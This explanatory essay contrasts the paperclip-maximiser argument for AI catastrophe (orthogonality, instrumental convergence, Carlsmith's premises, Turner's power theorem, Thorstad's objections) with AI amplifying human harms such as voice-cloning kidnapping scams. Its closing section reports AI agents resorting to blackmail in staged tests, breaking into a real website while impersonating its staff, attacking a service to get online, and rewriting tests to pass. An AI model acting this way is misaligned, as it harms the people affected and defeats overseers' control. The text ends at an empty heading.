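# The paperclip maximiser and the amplification of existing harms: two accounts of the danger from AI

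## What the two concerns are and how they differ

Two of the many worries about artificial intelligence (AI) have come to represent opposite sides of a public argument. One is that a very capable AI system will pursue a goal no human wants and do enormous damage in the process. The standard illustration is the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary machine. The other is that AI extends the harm people and institutions already do to one another, such as fraud, discrimination, surveillance and the pursuit of profit that harms others. This second worry draws on the amplification thesis, the general claim that technology multiplies existing human intentions and capacities rather than supplying or replacing them.

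### A factory order and a phone call

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave an early version of the paperclip story in his 2003 paper *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. A well-meaning team of programmers makes a mistake in designing the goals of an extremely intelligent machine, and it ends up with making paperclips as its top goal. It starts converting the earth, and then more and more of space, into paperclip factories, and it fights off anyone who tries to change its goal. In a later version, which appeared in a Vice piece on Bostrom, the owners perhaps built the machine to run their paperclip factory and asked it for as many paperclips as possible. Even without any hostility towards people, this machine has reasons to get rid of them, because they might switch it off, which would mean fewer paperclips, and because their bodies contain atoms that could become paperclips.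 The danger in the story is that a machine causes a catastrophe by carrying out an ordinary order, though the story depends on premises about intelligence and goals that a reader may well doubt.

The other concern is that today's AI makes existing harms, such as fraud, worse. *Scammers used AI to clone her daughter's voice and fake a kidnapping* (Arshad, 2026) describes one case. One morning in May 2026, a man telephoned Deborah Del Mastro, of Martinez, California, and told her that a Mexican drug cartel had kidnapped her 37-year-old daughter. He then played what sounded like the daughter crying for help. Del Mastro obeyed the caller for five hours, wired $5,400 to Mexico from several places, and went to a grocery store where she expected to find her daughter released. She called her daughter only after that, and the daughter had been at work the whole time.

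That article's headline treats the cloning as a fact, but according to CNN's *AI 'voice cloning' scams are on the rise*, Del Mastro only suspects it. The doubt matters less to the amplification thesis than one might expect, because the trick is older than cloning software. The Straits Times' *'20 minutes of terror'*, an agency report on similar cases, describes a familiar script in which a loved one is in trouble and needs money at once. It quotes a security executive who says that the voice may only have to sound believable for a few seconds. Cloning software makes the script easier to perform, but the plan and the greed come from the caller.

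Kentaro Toyama, a professor of community information at the University of Michigan, calls the general pattern the Law of Amplification. In *Toyama* (2023), a short notice of his views from the university's School of Information, he says that technology improves outcomes where the human forces behind it are positive and capable, and fails to where they are "negative, indifferent, or dysfunctional". One of his examples is face recognition, which helps responsible police departments catch suspects but leads sloppy officials to arrest innocent people. The thesis covers carelessness as well as malice, so it applies to the firms that sell the tools and not only to the fraudsters who use them. Arshad reports that when Consumer Reports assessed six voice-cloning products, four asked users only to tick a box confirming their legal right to clone the voice.

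An AI system's goal is the result towards which it steers its actions, as a chess program steers towards checkmate; the word implies no feelings or wishes. Misalignment is a mismatch between the goals a system acts on and those its makers or users want it to have. It can arise in more than one way, and readers have disagreed about which way the paperclip story illustrates. Many took the story as a warning about bad instructions, where someone asks for paperclips and gets them. *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly "Paperclip maximizer")*, a wiki entry on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety researchers, credits the first mention of the idea to the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky and reports that he meant something else. In his version, the makers give the machine some other goal, and its internal processes settle on one that looks arbitrary to any human.

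Superintelligence means an AI system far more capable than humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. Bostrom defines it as an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field, including social skills. His definition excludes the chess computer Deep Blue, which was good only at chess. It also excludes corporations and the scientific community, which do what no individual can but are too loosely joined to count as a single intellect. Nobody can hold a conversation with the scientific community as a whole, for example.

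An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The second half covers outcomes such as Bostrom's "false utopia", a world that people might now judge desirable but that has permanently lost things essential to human flourishing.

### Why "near-term" and "long-term" mislead

Writers on AI commonly classify the phone call as a "near-term" issue and the paperclip machine as a "long-term" one. Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, examined how researchers use these labels and found that they combine several meanings, sometimes within a single definition. For instance, one guide to working in AI policy defined near-term issues by date, as those society is dealing with today, and long-term issues by technology, as those that arise only or mainly once AI is much more advanced.

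The muddle affected a 2016 debate about whether superhuman AI could threaten humanity's existence. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni argued against the idea, citing survey data in which experts did not expect such AI any time soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom's argument, which Etzioni was attacking, did not depend on such AI arriving soon. On Prunkl and Whittlestone's reading, the two sides really disagreed about how important and how tractable it is to work on the problem now, which a survey about dates could not settle.

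One proposal separates four questions about a harm from AI: whether it comes from today's systems or much more advanced ones (capabilities), whether its effects fall on society now or much later (impacts), how well anyone understands it (certainty), and how large and severe it is (extremity). Each is a matter of degree. The first two concern time, while certainty and extremity have more to do with why a researcher might choose one problem over another.

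The phone call and the paperclip machine happen to sit at opposite ends of all four scales, but other cases are near on some scales and far on others, so two labels are not enough. Prunkl and Whittlestone ask whether injustices that current algorithmic systems perpetuate could have lasting and even irreversible consequences for inequality. Suppose a lender's scoring software turns down applicants from poor districts more often than it should. Families who cannot buy a house have less to leave to their children, who then apply for loans from the same districts, and the effect could outlast the software by generations. This harm is near on capabilities, because the software is ordinary, and far on impacts. Prunkl and Whittlestone place most of their own work roughly in this area, which they say others have neglected.

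*Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) points out that "long term" is also probably an inaccurate label for the difficulty of getting AI systems to do what people want, because that difficulty may cause significant harm within a decade, "if not already".

Four questions are better than one, though Prunkl and Whittlestone concede that they are not fully independent, because anyone who wants to work on the largest harms may have to accept speculation. The questions also do not separate two plainly different problems, a dictator who commands a superintelligence and a superintelligence that nobody commands. Both could get the same answers to all four questions, since both need very advanced AI, lie in the future, are speculative and could be catastrophic.

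### Where the harmful aim comes from

The two concerns differ in where the harmful aim comes from. A workable test is whether any person or institution wants the harm, or knowingly tolerates it to get something else. If so, the aim is human and the AI system serves it. If the system is pursuing a result that none of its makers, owners or users wanted or would accept, the aim is the system's.

The phone call passes this test easily, since the caller was after the money. The factory order is less clear, because somebody did ask for paperclips. But nobody asked for the earth to become a factory, and the owners would cancel the order if they could. Once the machine stops them from doing so, calling the goal theirs explains very little. This difficulty does not arise in Yudkowsky's version, because no human asked for what the machine pursues.

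Crossing the source of the aim with time gives four cells.

| | Present | Future |
|---|---|---|
| **Aim of people or institutions** | A caller uses a cloned voice to extort money from a mother | The makers of a superintelligence build it to serve only themselves |
| **Aim of the system** | A coding system, told to make a program pass its tests, rewrites the tests | A paperclip maximiser turns the earth into factories |

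The popular contrast between the two concerns takes in only the top left and the bottom right. The top right is easy to forget, and yet Bostrom put it in the same paper as the paperclips. When he lists ways in which the makers of a superintelligence might fail to give it benevolent goals, the first is that they decide to build it for a select group; the well-meaning team with its paperclip blunder comes second. The economist Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, complains that fears of "malicious superintelligence and killer robots" have overshadowed the political and economic risks of AI. His concern reaches into the future as well, and rogue machines are not its subject. (The word "malicious" does miss the point of the paperclip story. The Alignment Forum entry describes a machine that competent people design without malice, and the machine bears no malice either.)

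The bottom left is the least secure of the four. Its example is what engineers call reward hacking, scoring well on the measure of success without doing the task the measure was meant to capture. A few rewritten tests do little damage, and it is an open question whether such behaviour shows a goal in any strong sense or only a badly chosen measure. Bristow and colleagues left the question largely open in 2024 with the phrase "if not already".

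The line between the rows isn't perfectly sharp either. A company might train a system to get clicks, and the system might do it by making users angrier, which nobody at the company intended. If the company then finds out but leaves the system running because of the revenue, the harm moves from the bottom row to the top, even though the software hasn't changed.

Despite such cases, the distinction is useful because the two rows call for different remedies. Toyama concludes that people should not look to technology itself to fix problematic technology, and that the underlying human forces have to change through law, culture and social norms. Bostrom emphasises choosing the machine's top goal correctly at the start, since a superintelligence might be able to thwart any later attempt to stop it. An AI system that did exactly what its user wanted would prevent the harms in the bottom row, but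 it would leave those in the top row unchanged or make them worse, since the fraudster would have an obedient assistant. A society of honest people with excellent laws could still build a paperclip maximiser by mistake.

### The objection that the two camps are a caricature

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest language model, for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it. Another group of researchers objected that the letter focused too much on speculative risks and disregarded harms the industry was already causing. Exchanges like this one encouraged people to see the debate as a conflict between two hostile camps, which Bristow and colleagues label "Ethics" and "Alignment". They insist that this view is a caricature, and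 say they describe it only because it already shapes public debate.

There is a strong case against dividing people into two camps by these concerns. The camps overlap and disagree internally, and many people fit neither, including regulators, open-source developers and much of the world outside the rich countries. Members of both camps support many of the same policies and worry about competitive pressure and weak accountability in the companies that build AI.

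The terms used for the two concerns also do harm. "Short term" is inaccurate for bias, inequality and discrimination, which will persist for the foreseeable future. It can also belittle people who put these injustices first by suggesting that they are short-sighted, while "long term" flatters those who use it as far-sighted. Bristow and colleagues also object that "misalignment" is a euphemism when it describes a biased automated decision about someone's job prospects, credit score or criminal record. The test above partly supports this objection. If an employer knows that its hiring software is biased and keeps using it, the software is doing what the employer tolerates, and calling the result a mismatch of aims excuses the employer.

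So the objection is right that the contrast fails as a way of sorting people. Bostrom wrote about both rows of the grid. In the university profile *Are we doomed by AI?*, Toyama told Hindi (2026) that, "aside from the rogue AI-type scenarios", he thinks the worst aspect of AI is that people fail to see the harm in getting everything they want. He sets those scenarios aside but does not deny them.

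The contrast is still useful for sorting harms, and Bristow and colleagues need something like it themselves. Beyond the caricature, they identify two real differences that bear on it. The first is a moral disagreement about whether to serve the greatest number of people, including future generations, or to attend first to those who carry the heaviest burdens now. The second, which they call arguably one of the root differences, is about how likely AI is to escape human control. People close to the Alignment stereotype generally think that continued progress will eventually make it possible to build agents nobody can control, while people close to the Ethics stereotype think the chance of this in the foreseeable future is negligible. This second disagreement concerns the bottom row of the grid, so people on either side of it can take the whole top row seriously.

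## The paperclip maximiser argument, premise by premise

The paperclip story illustrates an argument with several premises, and a reader can accept some and reject others. The first is that a machine could be extremely intelligent and still have a goal that is worthless to people. The second is that almost any goal would give it reasons to gather resources and stay switched on. The rest are that people will have strong incentives to build such machines, will find it hard to give them the right goals, and will be unable to stop them afterwards. The story makes the first two premises vivid and assumes the rest.

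### Two origins and two readings

Bostrom's 2003 paper uses paperclips twice, first as an example of an arbitrary goal and later as the result of a mistake by well-meaning programmers. Bostrom doesn't specify the mistake. The programmers may have written down the wrong goal, or they may have written down a sensible one but built a machine that had a different goal. His 2014 book *Superintelligence* is more definite. Chapter notes on a reader's blog, *Superintelligence* (2020), quote a passage in which an AI that manages a factory is given the final goal of "maximizing the manufacture of paperclips" and goes on to convert the Earth into paperclips.

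Yudkowsky also has a claim to have invented the example. A contributor to an online discussion, *What's wrong with the paperclips scenario?*, points to a message Yudkowsky wrote on 11 March 2003. Bostrom's paper came out in the same year, and conference papers take months to reach print, so the dates do not show who thought of the example first. The Alignment Forum's *Paperclip maximizer* entry first credited Bostrom, then conversations between the two men, and then Yudkowsky alone.

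Yudkowsky's version of the story describes an inner alignment failure, in which training leaves the machine with a goal that nobody chose. AI researchers distinguish this from an outer alignment failure, in which the machine obeys a badly chosen instruction. Inner alignment failures are possible because developers do not write a modern system's goals into it line by line. They adjust the system repeatedly until it performs well, and more than one set of goals could produce the good performance. Suppose a company trains an assistant to keep an office running, and every well-run office in training happens to have a full stationery cupboard. The assistant could end up with the goal of keeping cupboards full, and nobody would find out until it had the chance to fill a large number of them.

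In October 2022 Yudkowsky complained that people kept reading the example as a story about obedience, and he called the lesson they drew from it "false and not valuable". The new name, "squiggle maximiser", is meant to prevent that reading. A squiggle is a tiny molecular shape, something like a paperclip, that happens to best satisfy a goal the machine has learned imperfectly. No factory owner would order squiggles, so the machine can't be making them out of obedience. Another participant in *What's wrong with the paperclips scenario?* had the more practical worry that, because nobody will in fact build a paperclip maximiser, people who rightly dismiss the example may also dismiss the risk.

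The renaming is better as advice on how to use the example than as history. Bostrom's factory manager is plainly an obedient machine. The Alignment Forum editors first presented the inner reading as the original intention, then later changed the sentence to attribute that claim to Yudkowsky. The choice of reading still matters, because better wording might fix a badly worded order, but no wording will help with a machine that is pursuing something else.

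Yudkowsky's *Paperclip maximizer* defines the machine in a way that fits both readings. The machine always takes the action it expects to lead to more paperclips. Its utility, the quantity it maximises, is proportional to the number of paperclips times the number of seconds each one lasts, so a thousand paperclips that last a year are worth slightly less to it than one that lasts 1,001 years. Nothing else counts, so no amount of human suffering can outweigh one extra paperclip. Much of the argument depends on this single-mindedness, which is rare in people.

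### Orthogonality

The argument requires that a highly intelligent system could keep a goal that seems stupid. Bostrom (2012) defends this possibility in *The Superintelligent Will* with the orthogonality thesis, which holds that intelligence and final goals are "orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary". A final goal is one that an agent pursues for its own sake, while an instrumental goal is a means to something else. The thesis means that more or less any level of intelligence could, in principle, go with more or less any final goal.

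This is easier to accept because Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and working out how to achieve goals, which doesn't include wisdom or goodness. He borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who imagined a man with a normal concern for his future pains except those that will fall on a Tuesday. When he plans ahead, this man prefers agony on a Tuesday to the mildest pain on any other day. Parfit argued that such a preference is irrational. Bostrom takes no position on that, but points out that the man could still be brilliant at getting what he wants. Similarly, even if some moral truths move everyone who fully understands them, a machine might plan superbly without fully understanding them.

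Bostrom allows a few exceptions. A very simple system could not hold very complex goals, because they would take too much memory, and an intelligent mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

The thesis is about what is possible, and Bostrom adds in a footnote that it doesn't imply that any particular goal would be easy to instil in practice. He suspects, though, that a goal such as counting the grains of sand on an island would be easier to build in than humanlike values. Salib and Goldstein (2025), in *Today's AIs Aren't Paperclip Maximizers. That Doesn't Mean They're Not Risky*, point out that the classic arguments generally rely on a stronger claim. They treat a powerful AI's goals as a random draw from all possible goals, and assume that few possible goals are compatible with human survival.

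The orthogonality thesis doesn't support the idea that an AI's goals are drawn at random. A sharp knife could be any colour, but knife makers don't choose colours by lottery. AI developers may be choosing goals by something like a lottery without meaning to, but we would have to examine their methods to find out, because the thesis is only about which minds are possible.

### Instrumental convergence

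Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis is that certain instrumental values are convergent because attaining them makes an agent more likely to achieve its final goal, for many different goals and in many different situations. He infers that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue these values. His candidates are staying in existence, keeping one's present final goals, becoming more intelligent, improving one's technology and acquiring resources. For example, a machine that makes paperclips and a machine that calculates the digits of pi could both use more electricity. Both also have a reason to guard their goals, since a paperclip machine that let someone change its goal to staples would be allowing a future with fewer paperclips.

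An agent with a limited goal may keep using resources after it has met that goal. Bostrom considers an agent whose final goal is to make exactly 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it can use extra resources to check the count again and again. Each check is worth less than the one before, but the agent continues as long as no other action has a higher expected value. *Superintelligence 12*, a summary of part of Bostrom's 2014 book, makes the same point with ten paperclips. Bostrom makes clear that the case assumes checking uses up nothing the agent cares about. Even a slight preference for saving electricity would eventually stop the checking.

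Bostrom's other qualifications also make his thesis narrower than the popular version. He notes that filing a tax return is a fairly convergent instrumental goal for people in modern societies, yet nobody would call it a drive. Intelligence isn't always worth having. The sea squirt larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself for life, and then digests part of its own brain. An agent might even give up a final goal on purpose, for instance to make its promises credible to others who can inspect its goals.

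A superintelligence has the strongest reason to expand without limit if it has no serious rivals and can send out self-copying spacecraft, because it can then acquire each new resource with almost no effort. An agent without that technology, or with equally powerful competitors, may not find expansion worthwhile. The paperclip machine that covers the earth in factories has therefore already overcome any serious rivals.

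### Carlsmith's six premises

Orthogonality and convergence make the disaster conceivable, but they leave open whether anyone will build the machine. Carlsmith (2022), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, examines what he sees as the core argument for concern. Joe Carlsmith wrote the report in 2021 as an analyst at Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organisation. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, restates Carlsmith's premises with short labels. They concern the period up to 2070:

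1. **Possibility.** Building AI systems that are powerful enough, and that plan and act towards goals, will become feasible and affordable.
2. **Incentives.** People will have strong incentives to build them.
3. **Alignment difficulty.** Aligned systems of this kind will be much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy.
4. **Power-seeking.** Some of the misaligned systems will seek power over humans in high-impact ways.
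5. **Disempowerment.** The problem will grow until humanity as a whole has lost its power.
6. **Catastrophe.** That loss will be an existential catastrophe.

A system with dozens of goals, none of them involving paperclips, could satisfy all six premises if it gave too little weight to people's welfare.

A critic needs to undermine only one premise to block the argument. Thorstad mentions that a critic could doubt that the technology will exist by 2070, argue that some kinds of disempowerment fall well short of catastrophe, or hold that a future without humans need not be worse, since wiser and more numerous successors might replace us. Thorstad himself targets instrumental convergence, because the premises about alignment difficulty and power-seeking both rely on it. If power is useful for nearly every goal, misaligned systems will tend to seek it, and developers will struggle to find any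 useful goal that does not give a system a reason to seek power.

### A theorem about power

Alexander Turner and colleagues tried to formalise convergence mathematically in *Optimal policies tend to seek power* (2021). Their model, which Thorstad presents in slightly simplified form, is a toy world with a finite number of states. An agent moves between states and collects a reward that depends on its current state. Later rewards count for less than earlier ones, at a discount rate γ between 0 and 1, and the closer γ is to 1, the more patient the agent. An optimal policy is a way of choosing moves that earns the highest total discounted reward.

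Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. The power of a state s is

Power(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V\*(s, γ) − R(s)]

V\* is the highest discounted total reward the agent could earn starting from s. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for s itself, because power should concern only the future. E is the average over the sets of rewards the agent might have, weighted by probability. The fraction at the front keeps the result finite for very patient agents.

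Suppose, for example, that the reward of every state is independent and equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. A dead end, where the agent stays for ever, has a power of 1/2, the average reward of one state. A junction from which the agent can move to either of two states and stay there has a power of 2/3, the average of the higher of two such rewards. The extra option therefore increases the reward the agent can expect, even before anyone knows which states it values.

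The theorem holds even when rewards are not evenly spread. Turner and colleagues take any set of beliefs about the rewards and shuffle the rewards among the states in every possible way. If the futures open from one state include a relabelled copy of those open from another, the first state has the greater power in at least as many shufflings as the second. A companion theorem covers agents' choices. When two moves lead into separate regions that the agent cannot otherwise reach, moving into the region with more options is optimal in at least as many shufflings as moving into the other. Models of this kind often represent shutdown as a dead end, so on most assignments of rewards, in this sense of "most", an optimal agent avoids it.

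In a simplified illustration that is not from the paper, an agent with no built-in survival instinct can pick any one of 100 end states, only one of which is shutdown. The states' rewards are independent random draws from the same range. Each state has an equal chance of being the best, so shutdown is best 1% of the time, and the agent avoids it the other 99%.

Turner and colleagues conjecture, but do not prove, that very patient optimal agents tend to gather resources to the detriment of any other agents around them. Their proofs concern optimal behaviour once the rewards are fixed. Their model does not include training, so it leaves out how an AI system comes to have one set of values rather than another.

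### Thorstad's objections

Thorstad starts with Bostrom's definition, which contains an easily missed inference from goal realisation to goal pursuit. Goal realisation is the claim that certain things, such as money or power, would raise the chances of achieving a wide range of goals. Goal pursuit is the claim that a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things. The second claim does not follow from the first, because an agent with several goals need not sacrifice the rest to one of them. Thorstad has plenty of uses for money, for example, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law.

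Even goal pursuit is too weak to support Carlsmith's conclusion, which requires what Thorstad calls catastrophic goal pursuit, in which agents seek so much power that their success would permanently disempower humanity. Most people want some money, but few rob banks to get it. Fewer still try to rule the world, partly because most of us don't want to.

The bank robbery example shows that convergence alone cannot establish the argument's conclusion. It doesn't refute Bostrom, who stipulates that his imagined machine has no scruples, but it shows that the argument needs a further premise about what else the machine values. The claim that the machine is misaligned provides that premise.

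Thorstad replies that misalignment is a matter of degree. A system that valued people drinking green tea slightly too much would be misaligned but no cause for worry. The argument requires a system that gives far too little weight to human disempowerment, or one that values some other goal so highly that an achievable amount of it outweighs the harm. He accepts that training can reward the wrong thing, that a learned goal can generalise badly to new situations, and that developers may fail to notice. But he thinks no known example comes close to the degree of misalignment a catastrophe would require.

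His first objection to the theorem is what he calls premise shifting. The theorem is about avoiding shutdown, which becomes relevant once a system is already trying to disempower people and someone proposes to switch it off. It gives no reason to think the system would have that aim. Power in Turner's sense means being well placed to achieve one's goals, so an agent devoted to saving the whales would seek it too.

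He is right that the theorem supports a different premise from the one in dispute. But shutdown avoidance matters even in a whale-saving machine, because developers who have made a small mistake in a system's goals can't correct it if the system resists being switched off.

Thorstad also asks whether the threat is durable, meaning hard to fix. He replaces the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states, which he names Dreamland. An agent that enters can move freely between these states but can never leave, and it does nothing there except something like counting sheep. If the network is large enough, it contains a copy of everything the other regions offer, and Turner's own theorem then implies that most optimal agents will enter.

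Reworking the illustration with 100 end states shows this. If 200 harmless states in Dreamland replace the one shutdown state, there are 299 states in all, and the agent's best state lies in Dreamland in 200 of 299 cases. Without any change to make the agent kinder, its chance of choosing a harmless retirement rises from 1% to about 67%.

Few people would trust their lives to this trick. A sophisticated agent would notice that the sheep are much alike and value all the states in Dreamland about equally. Thorstad has considerable sympathy for this response. But if the 200 states share a single reward, they count as one option again, and the figure falls back to 1%. The same situation therefore yields 1% or 67% depending on how it is divided into states, and the original 1% depended on such a division too. Defenders can either accept that Dreamland would work, which makes the threat easy to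 fix, or stop treating the number of states as a guide to behaviour and lose the argument for shutdown avoidance as well.

The last objection is that shuffled values are "motivationally inert", because an agent acts on the values it has. Thorstad describes an agent that values shutdown at 3 and every other state at 2 or less. Swapping the value of shutdown with that of a state worth 1 would make the agent avoid shutdown, as would most rearrangements, but with its actual values it will shut itself down.

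One could answer that it was lucky, and that slightly different training would have produced one of the rearrangements. Thorstad replies with the example of an old lady who wants to cross the street. He values helping her at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two values is just as possible mathematically, but he finds it implausible that other parents and other genes could easily have given him the swapped values. Adding blackmail and murder to the list of things he might do creates many more rankings on which he is a criminal, but it doesn't make him more dangerous.

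Thorstad then argues that a superintelligence with decent but imperfect training would reliably conclude that shutting itself down is better than disempowering humanity. This step looks weaker than the rest, because concluding that an option is better does not guarantee acting on that conclusion, as the orthogonality thesis holds. Thorstad could still be right that training shapes values as well as beliefs, but the analogy with his own upbringing supports him only as far as training an AI resembles raising a child.

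### Gallow's doubts, and machines that imitate

The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow questions the convergence thesis on more general grounds. As Thorstad reports, Gallow also finds that superintelligent agents may favour keeping their options open, but he argues that disempowering humans might close options by leaving fewer agents to interact with. A bias towards keeping options open also differs from a bias towards making them as secure as possible. Gallow concludes that nobody can show that AI systems will seek power in a troubling sense without assuming more about what those systems want. Salib and Goldstein summarise him as finding "grains of truth" in the thesis but rejecting the idea that it makes existential catastrophe the default.

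Becoming more intelligent is a less obvious means than it looks, too. Salib argued in 2024 that an AI has reason to hesitate before it builds a more powerful successor, since it could not guarantee that the successor would share its goals. Humans face the same difficulty with AI now. (They are building it anyway, which somewhat weakens the comforting side of the comparison.)

Salib and Goldstein's main objection is that the argument doesn't fit the machines people have actually built. Bostrom and Yudkowsky wrote before large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, which learn by imitating human text. If a system gets its abilities mainly from imitation, its goals should roughly resemble those of the people it imitates, and in conversation language models mostly seem to have vaguely human goals. If the classic argument were right, systems should also tend towards maximising as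 their reasoning improves. Salib and Goldstein see no maximisers of any kind among language models, and find it hard to imagine one consuming the world while re-counting a user's paperclips.

Salib and Goldstein, writing in May 2025, add a caveat about reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a system for results. Reasoning models begin as ordinary language models. A second phase of training then rewards long chains of reasoning that reach correct answers in fields such as mathematics, where software can check them. This resembles the training of AlphaZero, a program that mastered board games with strategies people found alien. Such models no longer purely imitate people, and their goals may drift away from human ones. The argument from imitation therefore weakens as more of a system's abilities come from reinforcement learning, and Salib and Goldstein already saw the industry shifting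 towards that method.

Salib and Goldstein do not conclude that humanlike AI would be safe either, since competition over scarce resources leads humans into crime and war. They expect similar competition between humans and AI systems. They propose a remedy that is as much legal as technical, which would let sufficiently capable systems make contracts, hold property and bring certain lawsuits.

Thorstad makes a related argument from a conversation with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that he describes as far from the best. The computer scientist Stuart Russell once imagined a superintelligence that is told to cure cancer as fast as possible and gives every living person tumours so that it can test treatments sooner. Thorstad gave GPT-4o the same goal and asked whether it would consider this method. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

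This counts against the obedient machine, which is supposed to follow an order so literally that it causes disaster. It counts much less against a machine whose training gave it some other goal, since such a machine could understand the order and give the same reassuring answer. Thorstad himself observes elsewhere in the paper that a system with hostile plans would have little reason to announce them. Tests of what language models do when they can act are better evidence than what they say.

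### What defenders can answer

Yudkowsky's inner reading is probably the best reply to the evidence from language models, because it never depended on a machine that misunderstands people. Bostrom adds a reason to be cautious about good behaviour in general. An agent whose only goal is to calculate digits of pi might promote human welfare for as long as that is the best way to get digits. If it could later get more digits by destroying humanity, its behaviour would change at once. Cooperation from a system that people can still switch off is therefore weak evidence of how it will behave when they can't. But if good behaviour never counts against the theory, its defenders need some other evidence for it, such as from inspecting what goes on inside the system.

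Another reply is that the danger may not require a wide range of intelligent agents to seek catastrophic amounts of power, which is what Thorstad demands an argument for. Carlsmith's fourth premise is only that some misaligned systems will seek power in high-impact ways, and one sufficiently capable system might be enough to cause a catastrophe. A defender can therefore concede most of what Thorstad says about typical agents and still worry about the exceptions. But the defender then gives up the claim that catastrophe is the normal result of building a superintelligence, which was a large part of the original alarm.

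Carlsmith's conclusion rests less on theorems than on the novelty of the situation. In a shorter version of his report, he compares AI development to building "a second advanced species", potentially much more powerful than ours, which nobody yet understands and which people may not be able to control. This doesn't provide the proof Thorstad demands, but it shifts the burden of proof to the people building AI. Someone about to create a more powerful species would normally want good grounds for thinking it safe, and a gap in the argument that it will kill us gives them little reason to think so.

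### From possible to probable

In their cautious forms, the orthogonality and convergence theses show that a superintelligence could, without contradiction, have a goal that is worthless to people, and that power would be useful to it for many such goals. This is enough to refute the assumptions that a sufficiently intelligent machine would be good and that a harmless-sounding goal would keep it harmless.

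Carlsmith estimates the probability of each premise, assuming the earlier ones are true, and multiplies the estimates. According to *Power-seeking AI and existential risk*, a summary of his report, he arrived at a roughly 5% chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2070, and a year later he raised it to more than 10%. Rohin Shah, writing in the Alignment Newsletter, made his own estimates before looking at Carlsmith's and got 3%, then decided he had given one premise too low a probability and moved to about 4%. He called the difference between his figure and Carlsmith's 5% tiny relative to their overall uncertainty. Nate Soares, in comments the newsletter also summarises, disagreed with Carlsmith on several points. For example, he expects advanced AI to arrive significantly earlier than Carlsmith does.

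These figures are judgements, and so is their product. A reader who gives each of the six premises 80% gets 26%, and one who gives each 60% gets just under 5%. Few people could say with confidence whether 80% or 60% better describes their belief about a premise such as the difficulty of alignment. Turner's theorem does not help them choose, because it counts shuffled rewards, and nobody knows how those correspond to the systems that developers will train.

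Thorstad's objections should lower some of the factors but not others. If the reader who began with 80% for every premise is persuaded by him and cuts the power-seeking premise to 20%, the product is still between 6% and 7%.

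## Whether current AI systems pursue goals nobody gave them

Bostrom and Yudkowsky wrote about hypothetical machines. By late 2026, researchers could compare parts of their argument with the behaviour of real AI agents, which are language models that carry out long tasks by operating software. Some of these agents had broken into computers that nobody had told them to access.

### What would count as evidence

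News reports use "going rogue" for several kinds of behaviour, which support the paperclip argument to very different degrees. The most familiar is reward hacking. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a program that was supposed to finish a boat race but instead kept circling to collect the same targets. The points for those targets were a proxy objective, something measurable that the designers used in place of what they valued. The program did well on the measure they gave it, and its behaviour can be explained without assuming it had any further aim.

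When an AI system takes an unsanctioned step towards an assigned task, somebody has asked for the result but not for the means. Suppose a customer asks an AI assistant to book a restaurant table, and it breaks into the booking system to cancel someone else's reservation. This is instrumental convergence on a small scale, and Bostrom's obedient factory manager would begin in much the same way.

A lasting goal of the system's own would be much stronger evidence. Such a goal should appear across unrelated tasks, persist when the instructions change, and sometimes make the system do worse at its current task. An office assistant with a lasting goal of filling the stationery cupboards would keep filling them after its owner had asked it to do the accounts. Yudkowsky's version of the story requires a goal of this kind, and one alarming episode can't establish it, because an episode usually involves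 only one task.

### Staged temptations

*Agentic Misalignment*, a 2025 Anthropic study, tested 16 models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and other developers in simulated scenarios where an obstacle stood between an agent and its goals. Models that would normally refuse harmful requests sometimes resorted to blackmail or helped with corporate espionage when the goal required it. In extreme scenarios, some took actions that could have led to a death. Models from every major developer in the study did at least some of this, according to Anthropic's summary, which is reproduced in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026). Anthropic knew of no such case in real use at the time.

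The summary attributes the behaviour to "deliberate strategic reasoning" and compares the models to a trusted colleague who turns against the company. This reasoning is the chain of thought, the text in which many current models write out their working before they act. Researchers read it as useful evidence of why a model acted, but it may not record everything that produced the action.

An obvious objection is that scenarios like these invite the behaviour. The designers decide which options are open, and if blackmail is the only one that works, a model trained on many thrillers may simply continue the story. The result would then show that the model can write such a scene, but not how it would behave in an office where nobody had set up the situation.

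An experiment from October 2026 lends this complaint some support. Trajectory Labs, a research company, asked agents for the official answers to nonexistent problems, supposedly from FrontierMath, a mathematics test belonging to the research organisation Epoch AI. It also told them repeatedly never to stop or give up. AndreyEx's Russian-language article *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт* reports that nobody told the agents to break into anything. About 40 of them nevertheless probed Epoch's live website for administrators' credentials and private records, and agents in the experiment posed as Epoch staff. The instructions called for the persistence but not the impersonation. When the researchers moved the test to a local copy of the site, some agents recognised the copy and went back to the real one. Trajectory Labs identified the model as Google's Gemini 4 Argon,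 which Epoch could not independently confirm.

The best reply to the complaint that such situations are contrived is that ordinary work can create them by accident. In its technical report on the July attack described below, OpenAI mentions a training task from 8 May 2026 in which an agent had to complete a spreadsheet that referred to several linked files. The agent couldn't open the files because it had no internet access, though OpenAI had not meant the task to be impossible. After reasoning for a long time, the agent tried to get online by attacking a service it was supposed to use for installing software, but the attack failed.

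The complaint is therefore a good reason not to use the blackmail results to predict how often agents will misbehave at work, but a much weaker reason to think that they will behave well.

### What rewarded cheating does elsewhere

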